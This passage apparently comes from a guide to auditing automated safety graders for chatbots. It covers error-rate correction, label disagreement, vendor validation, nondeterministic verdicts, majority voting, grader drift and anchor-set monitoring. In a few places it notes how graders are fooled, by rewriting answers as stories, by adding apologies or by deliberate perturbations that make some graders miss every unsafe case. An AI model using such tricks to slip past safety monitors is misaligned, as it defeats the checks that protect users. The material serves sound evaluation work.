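The raw interval is fairly narrow, but it doesn't include the corrected rate of 3.9%. In a simulation by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 graded answers and 200 labelled ones, intervals that ignored the grader's errors almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values of that rate. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time, which is the intended coverage.

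Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty about specificity. Six false alarms among 200 safe answers are compatible with a false-alarm rate between about 1.4% and 6.4%. At 6%, false alarms alone would account for all 60 flags, which is why the interval reaches zero. Labelling ten times as many safe answers narrows the interval by more than a third, while labelling ten times as many unsafe ones barely helps. The same paper's rule of thumb for dividing a labelling budget gives about six safe answers for each unsafe one in this example. An auditor who mainly wants to know how much harm the grader misses should still label more unsafe answers, because the estimate of sensitivity depends on them.

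Correcting a grader's errors requires human labels, and those labels alone may give a more precise estimate. If people labelled 250 random answers and found 10 unsafe, the interval for the unsafe rate would be 2.1% to 7.3%, narrower than the 0% to 7.4% from using the same number of labels to correct the grader. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. None of the seven graders they tested there was accurate enough to beat spending the whole budget on human evaluation, although GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on another benchmark.

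For a single audit, the earlier plan of labelling every flagged answer and a sample of the rest is better than either. With 260 labels, the auditor can estimate that between about 32 and 65 of the 1,000 answers are unsafe. The correction formula becomes more attractive when the auditor can reuse the labels for many later batches.

### When people disagree

These calculations treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that reviewers agree or that a fixed procedure settles their disputes. But people often disagree about what is harmful. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, two annotators using the same hazard categories disagreed on 29 of 200 answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports better results with outside workers who had first passed a ten-question quiz. The research team reviewed 90 labelling assignments and agreed with 95% of the harmful-or-harmless labels.

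When unsafe answers are rare, even a low rate of labelling error can greatly reduce a grader's measured sensitivity. Suppose reviewers in the invented example identify all 39 unsafe answers but also mislabel 2% of the 961 safe ones, or 19 answers, as unsafe. The grader correctly passes nearly all of those 19, and each pass counts as a miss. Its measured sensitivity falls from 80% to about 55% because of the labelling errors alone.

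At least two people should label each answer independently, with a third to settle disputes under rules written in advance. The auditor should report how often the first two disagreed. It also helps to calculate the result twice, once counting every disputed answer as unsafe and once counting them all as safe. If the conclusion changes, the definition of harm is probably too vague to support it, and a better grader wouldn't fix the definition.

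### Microsoft's published validation

Microsoft's transparency note describes how it compared Foundry's graders with human labels. For each risk area, people and the automated grader scored 500 English texts on the scale from 0 to 7. They also scored some images. Microsoft counted how often the two scores matched exactly, within one level and within two levels. It reports a "high rate" of approximate matches for self-harm and sexual content, and lower rates for violence and for hate and unfairness, but gives no figures.

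The two-level tolerance can hide the errors that an auditor most needs to know about. If a person scores an answer 5 and the grader scores it 3, Microsoft counts a match, but under the default threshold a 5 fails and a 3 passes. Even a one-level tolerance would match a 4, which fails, with a 3. A grader that returned 2 for every text would be within two levels of every human score from 0 to 4 and would never flag anything. If most of the 500 texts were harmless, that grader would have a high match rate and a sensitivity of zero. Microsoft acknowledges that the match rate might be higher if all the samples were harmless, but doesn't give the mix of harmless and harmful samples in its note.

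Microsoft attributes the lower match rates partly to differences between the human and automated guidelines. A mismatch could therefore mean that the grader made a mistake or that it correctly followed a different rule. Each text was a single turn, and Microsoft warns that the findings may not apply to longer conversations or other languages. This is a serious limitation when assessing a customer-service chatbot.

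Microsoft could fix much of this by using data it already has to publish a table of human scores against grader scores. Anyone could then calculate sensitivity and specificity at any threshold, though the difference in guidelines would remain. The note contains no error rates for the correction formula, so an auditor has to measure them.

### How accuracy changes with the text

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the share of unsafe answers differs between the new answers and the labelled sample. But the grader must flag the same fraction of unsafe answers in both sets, and the same fraction of safe answers in both sets. Input shift can break this condition. Four studies tested how easily that happens, but none tested Foundry's safety graders.

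A change of writing style alone can alter a grader's error rate. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight graders on 100 answers, half of them unsafe. They then had a language model rewrite the answers in different styles. People labelled the new versions without seeing the old labels and reached almost exactly the same judgements. The table shows the graders' results on the answers rewritten as stories.

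| Grader | Unsafe answers missed: original | Unsafe answers missed: story | Safe answers flagged: original | Safe answers flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

Each percentage is out of only 50 answers, so WildGuard's increase in misses is five answers and HarmBench's is twelve. Still, three of the four graders missed more harm in stories, while bullet points had little effect. An auditor of a fiction-writing tool shouldn't rely on error rates from ordinary chat. Eiras and colleagues also found that deliberate changes to an answer could make some graders miss every unsafe case, so error rates from ordinary text don't apply when someone is trying to fool the grader.

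Apologies are another superficial feature that can mislead a grader. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 graders choose the safer of two answers, using 2,303 pairs that had each been labelled by three people. In one test, the two answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4o preferred the copy with the apology by a net 83 percentage points. In a more realistic test with answers from two models, adding apologies to one model's answers raised that model's share of wins by 13 percentage points when GPT-4o was the grader.

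Models often apologise when they refuse a request, so a grader can agree with human labels on many test sets just by recognising apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that graders that agreed more with humans weren't necessarily better at ignoring such features. Foundry scores one answer at a time with its own prompt, so the effect could be smaller or absent there. An auditor can test for it by adding an apology to a few dozen answers known to be unsafe and grading them again.

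*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports the worst results for graders. The study used 100 harmful requests, four open-weight models as targets, and five methods of prompting them, from plain requests to automated attacks. It tested four graders on 2,746 of the labelled answers, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On plain requests, the HarmBench grader was right 45% of the time for answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of the time for answers from a larger Gemma model. Neither changing the threshold nor combining several graders solved the problem.

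These figures probably exaggerate how badly graders do on a whole audit. StrongREJECT had already flagged every answer in the study, which removed most of the obvious refusals. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, which kept the easy cases, the best grader agreed well with people, scoring 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. But when attacks rarely succeed, a few hard cases can determine most of the defect rate. The large differences between target models are also a good reason not to reuse error rates measured on another chatbot.

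The fourth study, *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026), changed the definition of harm and tested 13 graders on material in five languages, mostly users' requests. In one experiment, new safety definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the graders changed only about 5%. They were also about as accurate with no definition as with the standard one. When the researchers replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 1 and 2, the graders adapted more than twice as well. Apparently they could interpret the new definitions but still relied on the idea of safety learned in training.

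This is a particular problem for auditors who write their own grading prompts. Printing the prompt in an appendix shows what the instructions were, but the grader may not have followed them. Reviewers should label the sample under the same written policy, so that any departure by the grader counts as an error. Language also changes after a grader's training ends, so auditors need new labels from time to time. On 194 English prompts that used slang or mentioned events from after July 2024, short explanations of the new terms improved the graders' accuracy by about 10% on a standard measure.

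### Comparing two systems

The correction is most dangerous when an auditor uses it to compare systems for which the grader has different error rates. In an invented example, chatbot A gives unsafe answers 4% of the time and chatbot B 5%. The grader's specificity is 0.97 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.80 for A and only 0.50 for B, perhaps because B writes in a more literary style. The grader flags about 6.1% of A's answers and 5.4% of B's. If the auditor corrects both with A's error rates, the results are 4.0% for A and 3.1% for B. B is less safe but looks safer both before and after the correction, which slightly widens the gap.

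*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same kind of reversal in real data, although the graders checked correctness instead of safety. On a set of biology questions, Google's Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The raw verdicts of one grader, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval entirely below zero. The grader's J was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma.

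Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but the resulting interval of −64 to +53 points was too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated the gap.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each system, reporting the difference with a confidence interval, and making a weaker claim if the difference is large. A small difference doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. On maths questions, the two models were almost tied and the checks looked acceptable, but correcting both with the same error rates still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. An auditor who wants to rank two chatbots, or two versions of one chatbot, therefore needs human labels for both. If a grader favours models from its own maker, shared error rates will leave that bias in the result.

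### Using a grader with known errors

Human reviewers also make mistakes and, unlike software, get tired, so it would be unreasonable to reject a grader just because it is imperfect. The grader in the 1,000-answer example misses a fifth of the unsafe answers, and almost half of its flags are false alarms, but it is still very useful for finding harm. Someone who reads the 60 flagged answers will find about 31 unsafe ones, compared with two or three in 60 random answers.

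The same grader can support some claims about the overall rate, depending on how precise they are. If the client needs to show that fewer than 10% of answers are unsafe, even the widest interval in the table is narrow enough. None of the intervals can support a claim that the rate is below 1%, and a true rate near 3.9% would exceed that limit anyway.

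## Checking that the same input gets the same verdict

Error rates from a single run are calculated from one set of verdicts. If the auditor sends the same answers again later, some verdicts may differ even though the vendor has changed nothing. The number that differ depends mainly on how many answers are close to the line between pass and fail.

### Why identical requests get different verdicts

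The main cause is deliberate randomness. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and draws a token at random using those probabilities. The temperature, T, controls how strongly the draw favours the leading tokens. For a token with score z:

probability = e^(z/T) / (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

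In an invented example, a grader's next token at a temperature of 1 has a 55% chance of being "unsafe" and a 45% chance of being "safe". Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the chance of "unsafe" to 60%, and lowering it to 0.1 raises it to 88%. At 0, the software picks the token with the highest score instead of sampling, so the verdict should always be "unsafe", even though its score is still only slightly higher than that of "safe".

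*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) measured how temperature affects a grader's consistency by having it score 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation of an answer's five scores was 1.01 at a temperature of 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0, so some variation remained even at 0.

The remainder comes largely from vendors processing several customers' requests together in a batch to save money. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that batch size changes how the hardware splits up the long sums inside the model. Computers round at each step, so grouping the numbers differently can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

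The differences inside a model are usually tiny, and they change the next token only when two tokens are almost tied. But when a grader writes out its reasons before its verdict, there may be many near-ties, and one different word early on can lead to a different verdict. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, reports that Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different completions. With code that gives the same sums whatever the batch size, all 1,000 were identical. A customer of a hosted grader can't install that code or control how busy the server is.

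*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured how often this changes a verdict. Four graders on Google's cloud platform compared pairs of AI answers at temperature 0, ten times per pair. On one benchmark, the flip rate (how often two runs on the same pair gave different verdicts) was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures may be too low, because the platform could have returned stored replies instead of running the grader again.

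Verdicts flipped mostly on close calls. On the inputs where Gemini's verdict ever changed, two of its runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Yet its ten runs always put the same models in the top three and the top five, because most of the flips cancelled out. Totals can therefore be much steadier than individual verdicts, but the two Sonnet graders were noisy enough that their top three or top five changed in about half of the comparisons between runs.

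Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that safety graders also change their votes at temperature 0 when asked which of two answers is safer. They argue that such a change may be reasonable, because it can mean that the grader judges the two answers about equally safe. This explanation is less reassuring when the grader has to pass or fail a single answer and the result decides whether a product can launch.

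Customers can't always choose the temperature. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 return an error if a customer sets the temperature to anything but the default.

### A missing setting in Japan's evaluation code

A developer can also leave the temperature at its default by accident. In September 2025, Japan's AI Safety Institute released aisev, an open-source set of tools for putting its guidance on safety testing into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, found that the code called its grader without specifying a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1. Over 20 identical runs, verdicts on items near the boundary disagreed up to about 50% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

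Tamba then tried to stop the verdicts from flipping, in tests that took 690 calls and covered two providers, three tiers of model and five combinations of sampling settings. A temperature of 0 reduced the flips but didn't stop them. Even when Tamba restricted the grader to its single most likely next token (the setting top_k=1), the verdicts on 1 or 2 of 7 borderline items still changed.

Seven items are too few to estimate how often verdicts flip in a whole evaluation, and borderline items are the most likely to flip. The missing setting is the more useful finding, and Tamba could find it because the code is public. If a vendor made the same mistake inside a closed grader, a customer could discover the effect only by sending the same input repeatedly.

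### Zhu and Zhang's stability tests

The most thorough test of repeatability comes from Zhu and Zhang (2026), *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*. They planned to study whether a model could predict from a partly finished arithmetic solution whether the final answer would be right. They set minimum standards for the grader's stability in advance and agreed to stop if it failed to meet them. It failed twice, so they never ran the main study.

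In the first campaign, the grader read four partial solutions to each problem and estimated the probability that each was correct. When Zhu and Zhang repeated some of the requests at temperature 0, the estimates typically moved by less than one percentage point, well within the limit. But the order of the four solutions changed so much that the typical correlation between the original and repeated rankings was 0.40, below the standard of 0.90 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship).

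In about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were all right or all wrong, which left nothing to rank, and the smallest gap between two estimates was typically less than a billionth. Tiny numerical changes were enough to reorder the estimates. More repeats wouldn't have helped, because in a simulation with up to 748,000 calls, the ranking never met the standard in 500 attempts.

In the second campaign, the grader ranked ten solutions at a time. At least 24 hours later, Zhu and Zhang resent 100 of the requests byte-for-byte. The full ranking matched in 78 cases, short of the required 99. Every request succeeded, and all the recorded metadata was the same on both days, so an auditor who checked only the logs would have seen no problem.

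The 22% mismatch rate counts any change in a ranking of ten, which contains 45 pairs that could swap. In the same 100 replays, the top choice matched 95 times and 98.6% of the pairs kept their order. A verdict of safe or unsafe is a single decision, so the 22% rate does not mean that 22% of safety verdicts would change overnight. The two campaigns logged 52,988 request attempts, but the main results rest on 31 groups of solutions and 100 replays. The problems were also unusually hard to rank, and they tested arithmetic rather than safety.

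The follow-up tests are more helpful for an auditor because they rule out some easy remedies. Waiting made no difference, as full rankings agreed 80.5% of the time within a day and 80.0% between days. Changing provider didn't solve the problem either. Zhu and Zhang tested a different model from each of four providers and found typical same-day agreement of 74% for Mistral, 78% for Alibaba's Qwen, 85% for OpenAI and 88% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's system fingerprint never changed during its test. OpenAI's did, but replies with the same fingerprint agreed no more often than replies with different ones.

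Zhu and Zhang also ran an open-weight model on a separate server, using software designed to remove the effect of batch size. Among well-formed replies, full rankings agreed 98.7% of the time when the server was otherwise idle, but only 89.3% when it was also handling eight other streams of requests. They tested only one model on one server, but the result is a good reason to test a self-hosted grader under its normal load.

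### How many repeats a majority needs

One remedy is to send each answer several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a grader usually passes a particular answer but fails it 30% of the time. (This example and the table below are invented.) If q is the chance of the minority verdict on one call, the chance that it wins a vote of n calls, where n is odd, is:

sum over all k greater than n/2 of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

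C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k calls out of n. With q = 0.30, a majority vote over 5 calls still gives the minority verdict about 16% of the time, and a majority vote over 11 calls gives it about 8% of the time.

| Minority verdict on one call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% | Under 0.01% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 8% | 3% |
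| 45% | 43% | 41% | 37% | 32% |

Voting works well for answers that are already fairly stable and badly for those near 50%. The formula also assumes that the calls are independent. Calls sent within the same second may share a batch, so it is safer to spread them out.

Real graders show the same pattern. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini to choose the better of two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. Yagubyan's flip rate, the share of verdicts that differ from the most common one, averaged 13.6% at temperature 1. At temperature 0, it fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini.

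At a temperature of 1, a single call matched the majority verdict from all 50 calls about 87% of the time. On average, 90% agreement took three calls and 95% took 11. For the 15 questions with the highest flip rates, 90% took 15 calls and 95% took more than 50. An auditor who sends every answer 11 times will make most of those calls on answers that didn't need them, but still too few on the answers whose verdicts flip most often.

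These numbers don't necessarily apply to safety graders. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, which makes flips more likely, and shuffled the order of the two answers between calls, so some flips may be due to position. Reports also need to define "flip rate". If an answer gets the minority verdict 30% of the time, its flip rate is 30% by Yagubyan's definition but 42% by Ayyagari's, which is the probability that two runs disagree (2 × 0.3 × 0.7).

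Majority voting can also change the defect rate. Suppose that out of 1,000 answers the grader always fails 12, always passes 938, and fails each of the other 50 about 30% of the time. A single run fails 27 answers on average, a defect rate of 2.7%. If the auditor takes the majority verdict of 11 runs, only about 4 of the 50 borderline answers fail, and the rate drops to 1.6% even though the chatbot and the grader are the same. Sensitivity and specificity measured with single calls no longer apply to these majority verdicts. The auditor can either measure them again using the same voting rule or average the defect rates of several complete runs, which would leave the expected rate at 2.7%.

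### Running a pilot

Zhu and Zhang estimate that a pilot of about a thousand calls, or 2% of their total, would have shown that their standards could not be met. An auditor can run a similar check before the main evaluation.

1. Set the temperature and seed explicitly if the vendor allows it, and switch off any reuse of stored verdicts.
2. Choose about 200 stored answers, half at random and half near the threshold. With Foundry's violence grader, those are answers with scores of 3 or 4. Don't generate new answers, because the chatbot varies too. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), the flip rate for one Llama model's decisions to refuse or comply was 5.1% at temperature 0 and 23.6% at a temperature of 1.
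3. Grade each answer ten times, over at least two days and at both busy and quiet hours.
4. Count the answers whose verdict ever changed, how often pairs of runs disagreed, and how many calls returned no usable verdict. Keep the random half separate, since only that half represents the full test set. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, about 24% of one grader's replies had no readable verdict, mostly because they ran into the length limit. Requiring a fixed reply format almost eliminated the problem.
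5. Decide how many repeats to use and how to combine them before the main run starts, then keep every verdict. Grading only the failed answers again, and accepting any pass, can only lower the defect rate.

Ten calls won't expose every unstable answer. If each call has a 5% chance of returning the minority verdict, all ten will agree about 60% of the time. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs and Yagubyan at least ten, but a grader that almost never changes its verdict in the pilot needs fewer in the main evaluation.

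The report should give the flip rates beside the defect rate. If the auditor graded the 1,000 invented answers ten times each, the entry might look like this.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Defect rate, average of ten runs | 2.7% |
| Lowest and highest run | 2.2% and 3.2% |
| Answers whose verdict ever changed | 49 of 1,000 |
| Pairs of runs that disagreed, all answers | 2.1% |
| Pairs of runs that disagreed, answers that changed | 43% |
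| Calls with no usable verdict | 6 of 10,000 |

The fourth row looks reassuring by itself. The fifth shows that on the unstable answers the grader is not far from guessing.

### Setting the pass mark

Suppose the client passes any chatbot with a defect rate of 3% or lower. The hypothetical chatbot averages 2.7%, but about one run in seven will exceed 3% by chance. A developer who gets a failing result could run the test again and would probably pass.

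The pass mark needs a margin larger than the grader's variation. With 50 unstable answers, the number of failures in one run has a standard deviation of √(50 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 3.2 answers, which is 0.32 percentage points. A margin of two standard deviations is about 0.65 points, so on a single run the chatbot should pass at 2.3% or below and fail at 3.7% or above. Results in between need more runs or human review. Averaging ten runs reduces the margin to about 0.2 points, which is small enough for the chatbot's 2.7% to pass.

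The same reasoning applies when an auditor compares two releases on the same prompts. If both have a similar number of unstable answers, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.46 points, so a change of less than 0.9 points could come from the grader alone. If scores vary more from run to run than this calculation predicts, the auditor should use the larger observed variation, because server conditions may be affecting many verdicts at once.

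This margin applies to a fixed set of answers. If the auditor is instead estimating the defect rate for a wider population from a random sample of prompts, the usual confidence interval already covers independent flips, so adding the margin would count them twice. Neither calculation corrects for the grader's consistent errors.

### Repeatable and wrong

Even a perfectly repeatable grader can make the same mistakes every time. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested how consistently 16 graders chose between two answers. Qwen 3 8B agreed with itself the most, scoring 0.992 out of 1, but it was also the most biased by the position of the answers. With their order balanced, an unbiased grader would choose the first answer half the time, and Qwen's rate was 19 percentage points off. Its accuracy was also among the worst on a harder benchmark with objectively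 correct answers.

Repeating a test with one grader also can't show where another would give a different verdict. Ayyagari checked 15 expected results of the form "model A beats model B". Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed 12 of them in every run, but only 8 were confirmed in every run by every grader that tested them.

Flips are still useful for deciding which answers people should read first, because they show which ones are difficult for the grader. The sample for human review also needs answers with unanimous verdicts, because some of those verdicts may be wrong too.

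## Detecting that the grader has changed

A pilot shows how much a grader's verdicts vary over a few days, but audits are often months apart. In that time the vendor can retrain the grader, rewrite its prompt or change a threshold. The best-documented example of such a change involves a free Google service that researchers used for years to measure toxic language.

### Perspective API

Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched Perspective API in 2017. A user sends a short text and gets back a score between 0 and 1 for toxicity, which Jigsaw defines roughly as rudeness or disrespect likely to make people leave a discussion. Major publishers, including the New York Times, built the API into their comment systems, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day.

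It also became a standard tool for testing AI. Jigsaw's head of engineering and product told Tech Brew (2023) that companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it to help evaluate the toxicity of their models' output. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the service. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and another 29 used it to filter the models' training data.

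Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without publishing a changelog or letting users request an earlier version. It announced updates only in a discussion group, and said it couldn't announce all of them. A researcher who scored the same text in two different years therefore couldn't reliably tell whether the same model had scored it both times.

In 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether a language model will continue with something toxic (their work is summarised by Hartmann and colleagues). Although the text was the same, around 10,000 openings went from toxic to non-toxic and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%.

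Rescoring also changed the order of the 37 models on the toxicity benchmark in HELM, a widely used set of tests for language models. Subtracting a fixed amount from every model's old score couldn't have corrected this, because it would have kept the old order. Anyone who compared a new model's fresh score with an older model's published score could have credited the new model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective.

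Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a standalone tool and offers no direct help with migration. Jigsaw stopped accepting access requests in February, so only existing users can still score anything. An auditor who expects to compare old Perspective results with later ones should rescore the stored outputs before the end of the month and save the date and threshold with the scores.

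Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Developers of a new grader can run it on those texts and compare the results with Perspective's. But they can't use the archive to score a new chatbot's answers, or to find out what scores an earlier version of Perspective would have given.

Jigsaw was more open than most vendors. It published descriptions of its models and training data, along with its own findings of bias, which is partly why outsiders know so much about what went wrong. Hartmann and colleagues warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than competitors that outsiders cannot inspect.

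### How an update changes the defect rate

The hypothetical grader from the earlier example had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. It flagged 60 of 1,000 answers, and 39 of the 1,000 were truly unsafe. Suppose the vendor updates it to a version with a sensitivity of 0.65 and a specificity of 0.99. Six months later the auditor retests the chatbot, which hasn't changed and still gives 39 unsafe answers.

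| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged, out of 39 | 31 | 25 |
| Safe answers flagged, out of 961 | 29 | 10 |
| Defect rate | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Wrong verdicts | 37 | 24 |

The defect rate falls by more than 40%, and the developer would naturally take the credit. The vendor could also truthfully say the grader is more accurate, since it now makes 24 mistakes per 1,000 answers instead of 37. But it now misses 14 unsafe answers instead of 8, and its overall accuracy improved only because most answers are safe.

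Correcting for the grader's errors makes the estimate less accurate if the auditor uses the old error rates. The correction then changes 3.5% to about 0.6%, when the true rate is still 3.9%. Using the new error rates gives the right answer, but an auditor who doesn't know about the update has no reason to measure them again.

The change in this example is grader drift, not input shift, because the grader changed and the text didn't. Researchers don't use these terms consistently. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, use "judge drift" for a fixed grader that loses agreement with people as the conversations change, which is input shift. They studied German and English shopping conversations, graded for toxicity, bias and personalisation. To correct the drift, they revise the grader's prompt as new human ratings arrive, up to six times in a stream of 500 messages. This may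 suit a developer who wants the most accurate grader at any moment, but for an auditor, each revision changes the grader and so introduces grader drift.

### Building an anchor set

An anchor set is a fixed collection of human-labeled items that the auditor regrades at intervals. The chatbot can't affect the results, because the items are stored text. If the verdicts change by more than the grader's usual random variation, something in the grading has changed.

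1. Collect answers from earlier audits, including all the kinds of harm and all the languages that the audit covers. Include plenty of answers that are close to the threshold, since a small change in the grader will affect those first.
2. Have people label the answers in the way described earlier for measuring error rates. Then freeze the items and labels, and store a hash of the file.
3. Grade the whole set several times within a few days. This gives a baseline and shows how many verdicts change when the grader presumably hasn't.
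4. Grade the set again immediately before and after the main run of every audit, because an update could arrive in the middle. An auditor who monitors a product between audits should also do this monthly, and whenever the vendor announces a change.
5. Use the same prompt, threshold, settings and route each time, with any reuse of stored verdicts switched off.
6. Compare the verdicts item by item, and keep the raw responses.

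The choice of anchors must not depend on the verdicts in the baseline run. Suppose the auditor keeps only unsafe answers that the grader flagged in that run. Some were borderline and were flagged by chance, so a few will pass next time even if the grader is the same. No answers can change from passed to flagged to offset these, because the auditor excluded the ones that passed. The result would look like a fall in sensitivity. An auditor who selects by verdict can avoid this by running a new baseline on the selected anchors.

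### Comparing verdicts before and after

Suppose the anchor set includes 200 unsafe answers, and the auditor grades them before and after the invented update.

| | Flagged after | Passed after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 126 | 34 | 160 |
| Passed before | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

Sensitivity fell from 160 out of 200 (80%) to 130 out of 200 (65%). To find out whether chance could explain this, the auditor looks only at the 38 answers whose verdict changed. If the grader were the same and its verdicts varied at random, a change from flagged to passed would be as likely as the reverse, so the 38 changes should behave like 38 tosses of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 4:

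p = 2 × [C(38, 0) + C(38, 1) + C(38, 2) + C(38, 3) + C(38, 4)] / 2³⁸

The sum in brackets is 82,993 and 2³⁸ is about 275 billion, which makes p about 0.0000006. Chance is not a plausible explanation.

The auditor also needs the size of the change. If b answers changed one way and c the other, out of n, the change in sensitivity is (b − c)/n, and its standard error is:

standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n

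Here the change is 15 percentage points with a standard error of 2.9, so the 95% confidence interval is about 9 to 21 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples of 200 would give a wider interval, about 6 to 24 points, because it ignores that both runs used the same answers.

A change in specificity is harder to detect. Among 200 safe anchors, the update would reduce false alarms from about 6 to 2. If four verdicts changed in one direction and none in the other, p would be 0.125, and most auditors would report no detectable change. Yet fewer false alarms did most to lower the defect rate, accounting for 19 of the 25 flags that disappeared. With 500 safe anchors, false alarms would fall from about 15 to 5, and if 11 verdicts changed in one direction and one in the other, p would be 0.006. An anchor set for a chatbot that is usually safe therefore needs more safe answers than unsafe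 ones.

The McNemar test can also miss a large change if it is balanced. If 20 anchors changed from flagged to passed and 20 from passed to flagged, p would be 1, even though a fifth of the verdicts had changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, uses the share of items whose outcome differs between two versions. This simpler statistic would catch such a change. For the 200 unsafe anchors, it is 19%. The auditor should compare that with the share that changed between baseline runs, and read the answers whose verdicts changed.

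A result of no significant change does not show that the grader's sensitivity stayed the same, so the report should also give the interval for the change. If three anchors changed in each direction, that interval would run from about −2.4 to +2.4 percentage points. The auditor could then say that any change in sensitivity on these anchors was probably smaller than about 2.4 points.

Repeated testing also raises the risk of false warnings. If an auditor tests the anchors every month and treats any p-value below 0.05 as a warning, the chance of at least one false warning in a year could be as high as 46%, even if the grader never changes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive versions of graders with exact McNemar tests, and used a stricter significance threshold because it ran 18 of them. That works when the number of tests is known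 in advance, but continuous monitoring has no fixed number.

### Li's method for continuous monitoring

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a test that users can check after every new result without the risk of a false alarm exceeding a fixed limit. The test is also meant to show whether the product got worse or the grader changed.

In Li's main set-up, a cheap grader scores all of a product's answers, and a better grader, which the company trusts, scores about 30% of them. A first alarm goes off if the product's scores fall. Li adds 200 anchors whose human labels never change. After every fifth answer, the software picks an anchor at random and sends it to the trusted grader. It then calculates the gap between the new score and the human label, rescaled to between 0 and 1.

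The second alarm works like a series of bets that the grader has changed. The software starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and updates it after each anchor. To detect a stricter grader, it uses:

new wealth = old wealth × [1 + stake × (baseline gap − current gap)]

The baseline gap is the original grader's average gap over the whole anchor set. The stake depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the current gap equals the baseline on average, so the bet is fair and wealth doesn't grow on average. By a theorem Jean Ville published in 1939, the chance that wealth ever reaches 100 is then at most 1 in 100, however often anyone checks.

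Li tracks up to five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and bets on each in both directions, making up to ten bets. If the grader has not changed, the chance that any bet ever reaches 100 is therefore at most 10%.

As a simplified example, suppose a stricter prompt lowers a grader's scores by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.06 after rescaling. If scores fell by exactly that much on every anchor and the stake stayed at 1, wealth would grow by 6% with each anchor and pass 100 at the 80th. Real score changes vary, so some bets lose and detection usually takes longer.

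When the product alarm goes off, Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm has already gone off or does so within a set number of further answers. Otherwise, it attributes the change to the product. The waiting period is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the product's scores and may set off the product alarm first.

Li tested the method on ratings of assistants' answers and of summaries. The table gives the results with a waiting period of 300 answers for the stricter prompt.

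| Test | Assistants' answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Change of model detected | 60 of 60 runs | 50 of 60 runs |
| Same change, with 50 anchors and a quarter as many gradings | 4 of 60 | 4 of 60 |
| Stricter prompt correctly attributed to the grader | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| False alarms from Li's test when nothing changed | 3% of streams | 3% of streams |
| False alarms from a rolling test when nothing changed | 75% of streams | 67% of streams |

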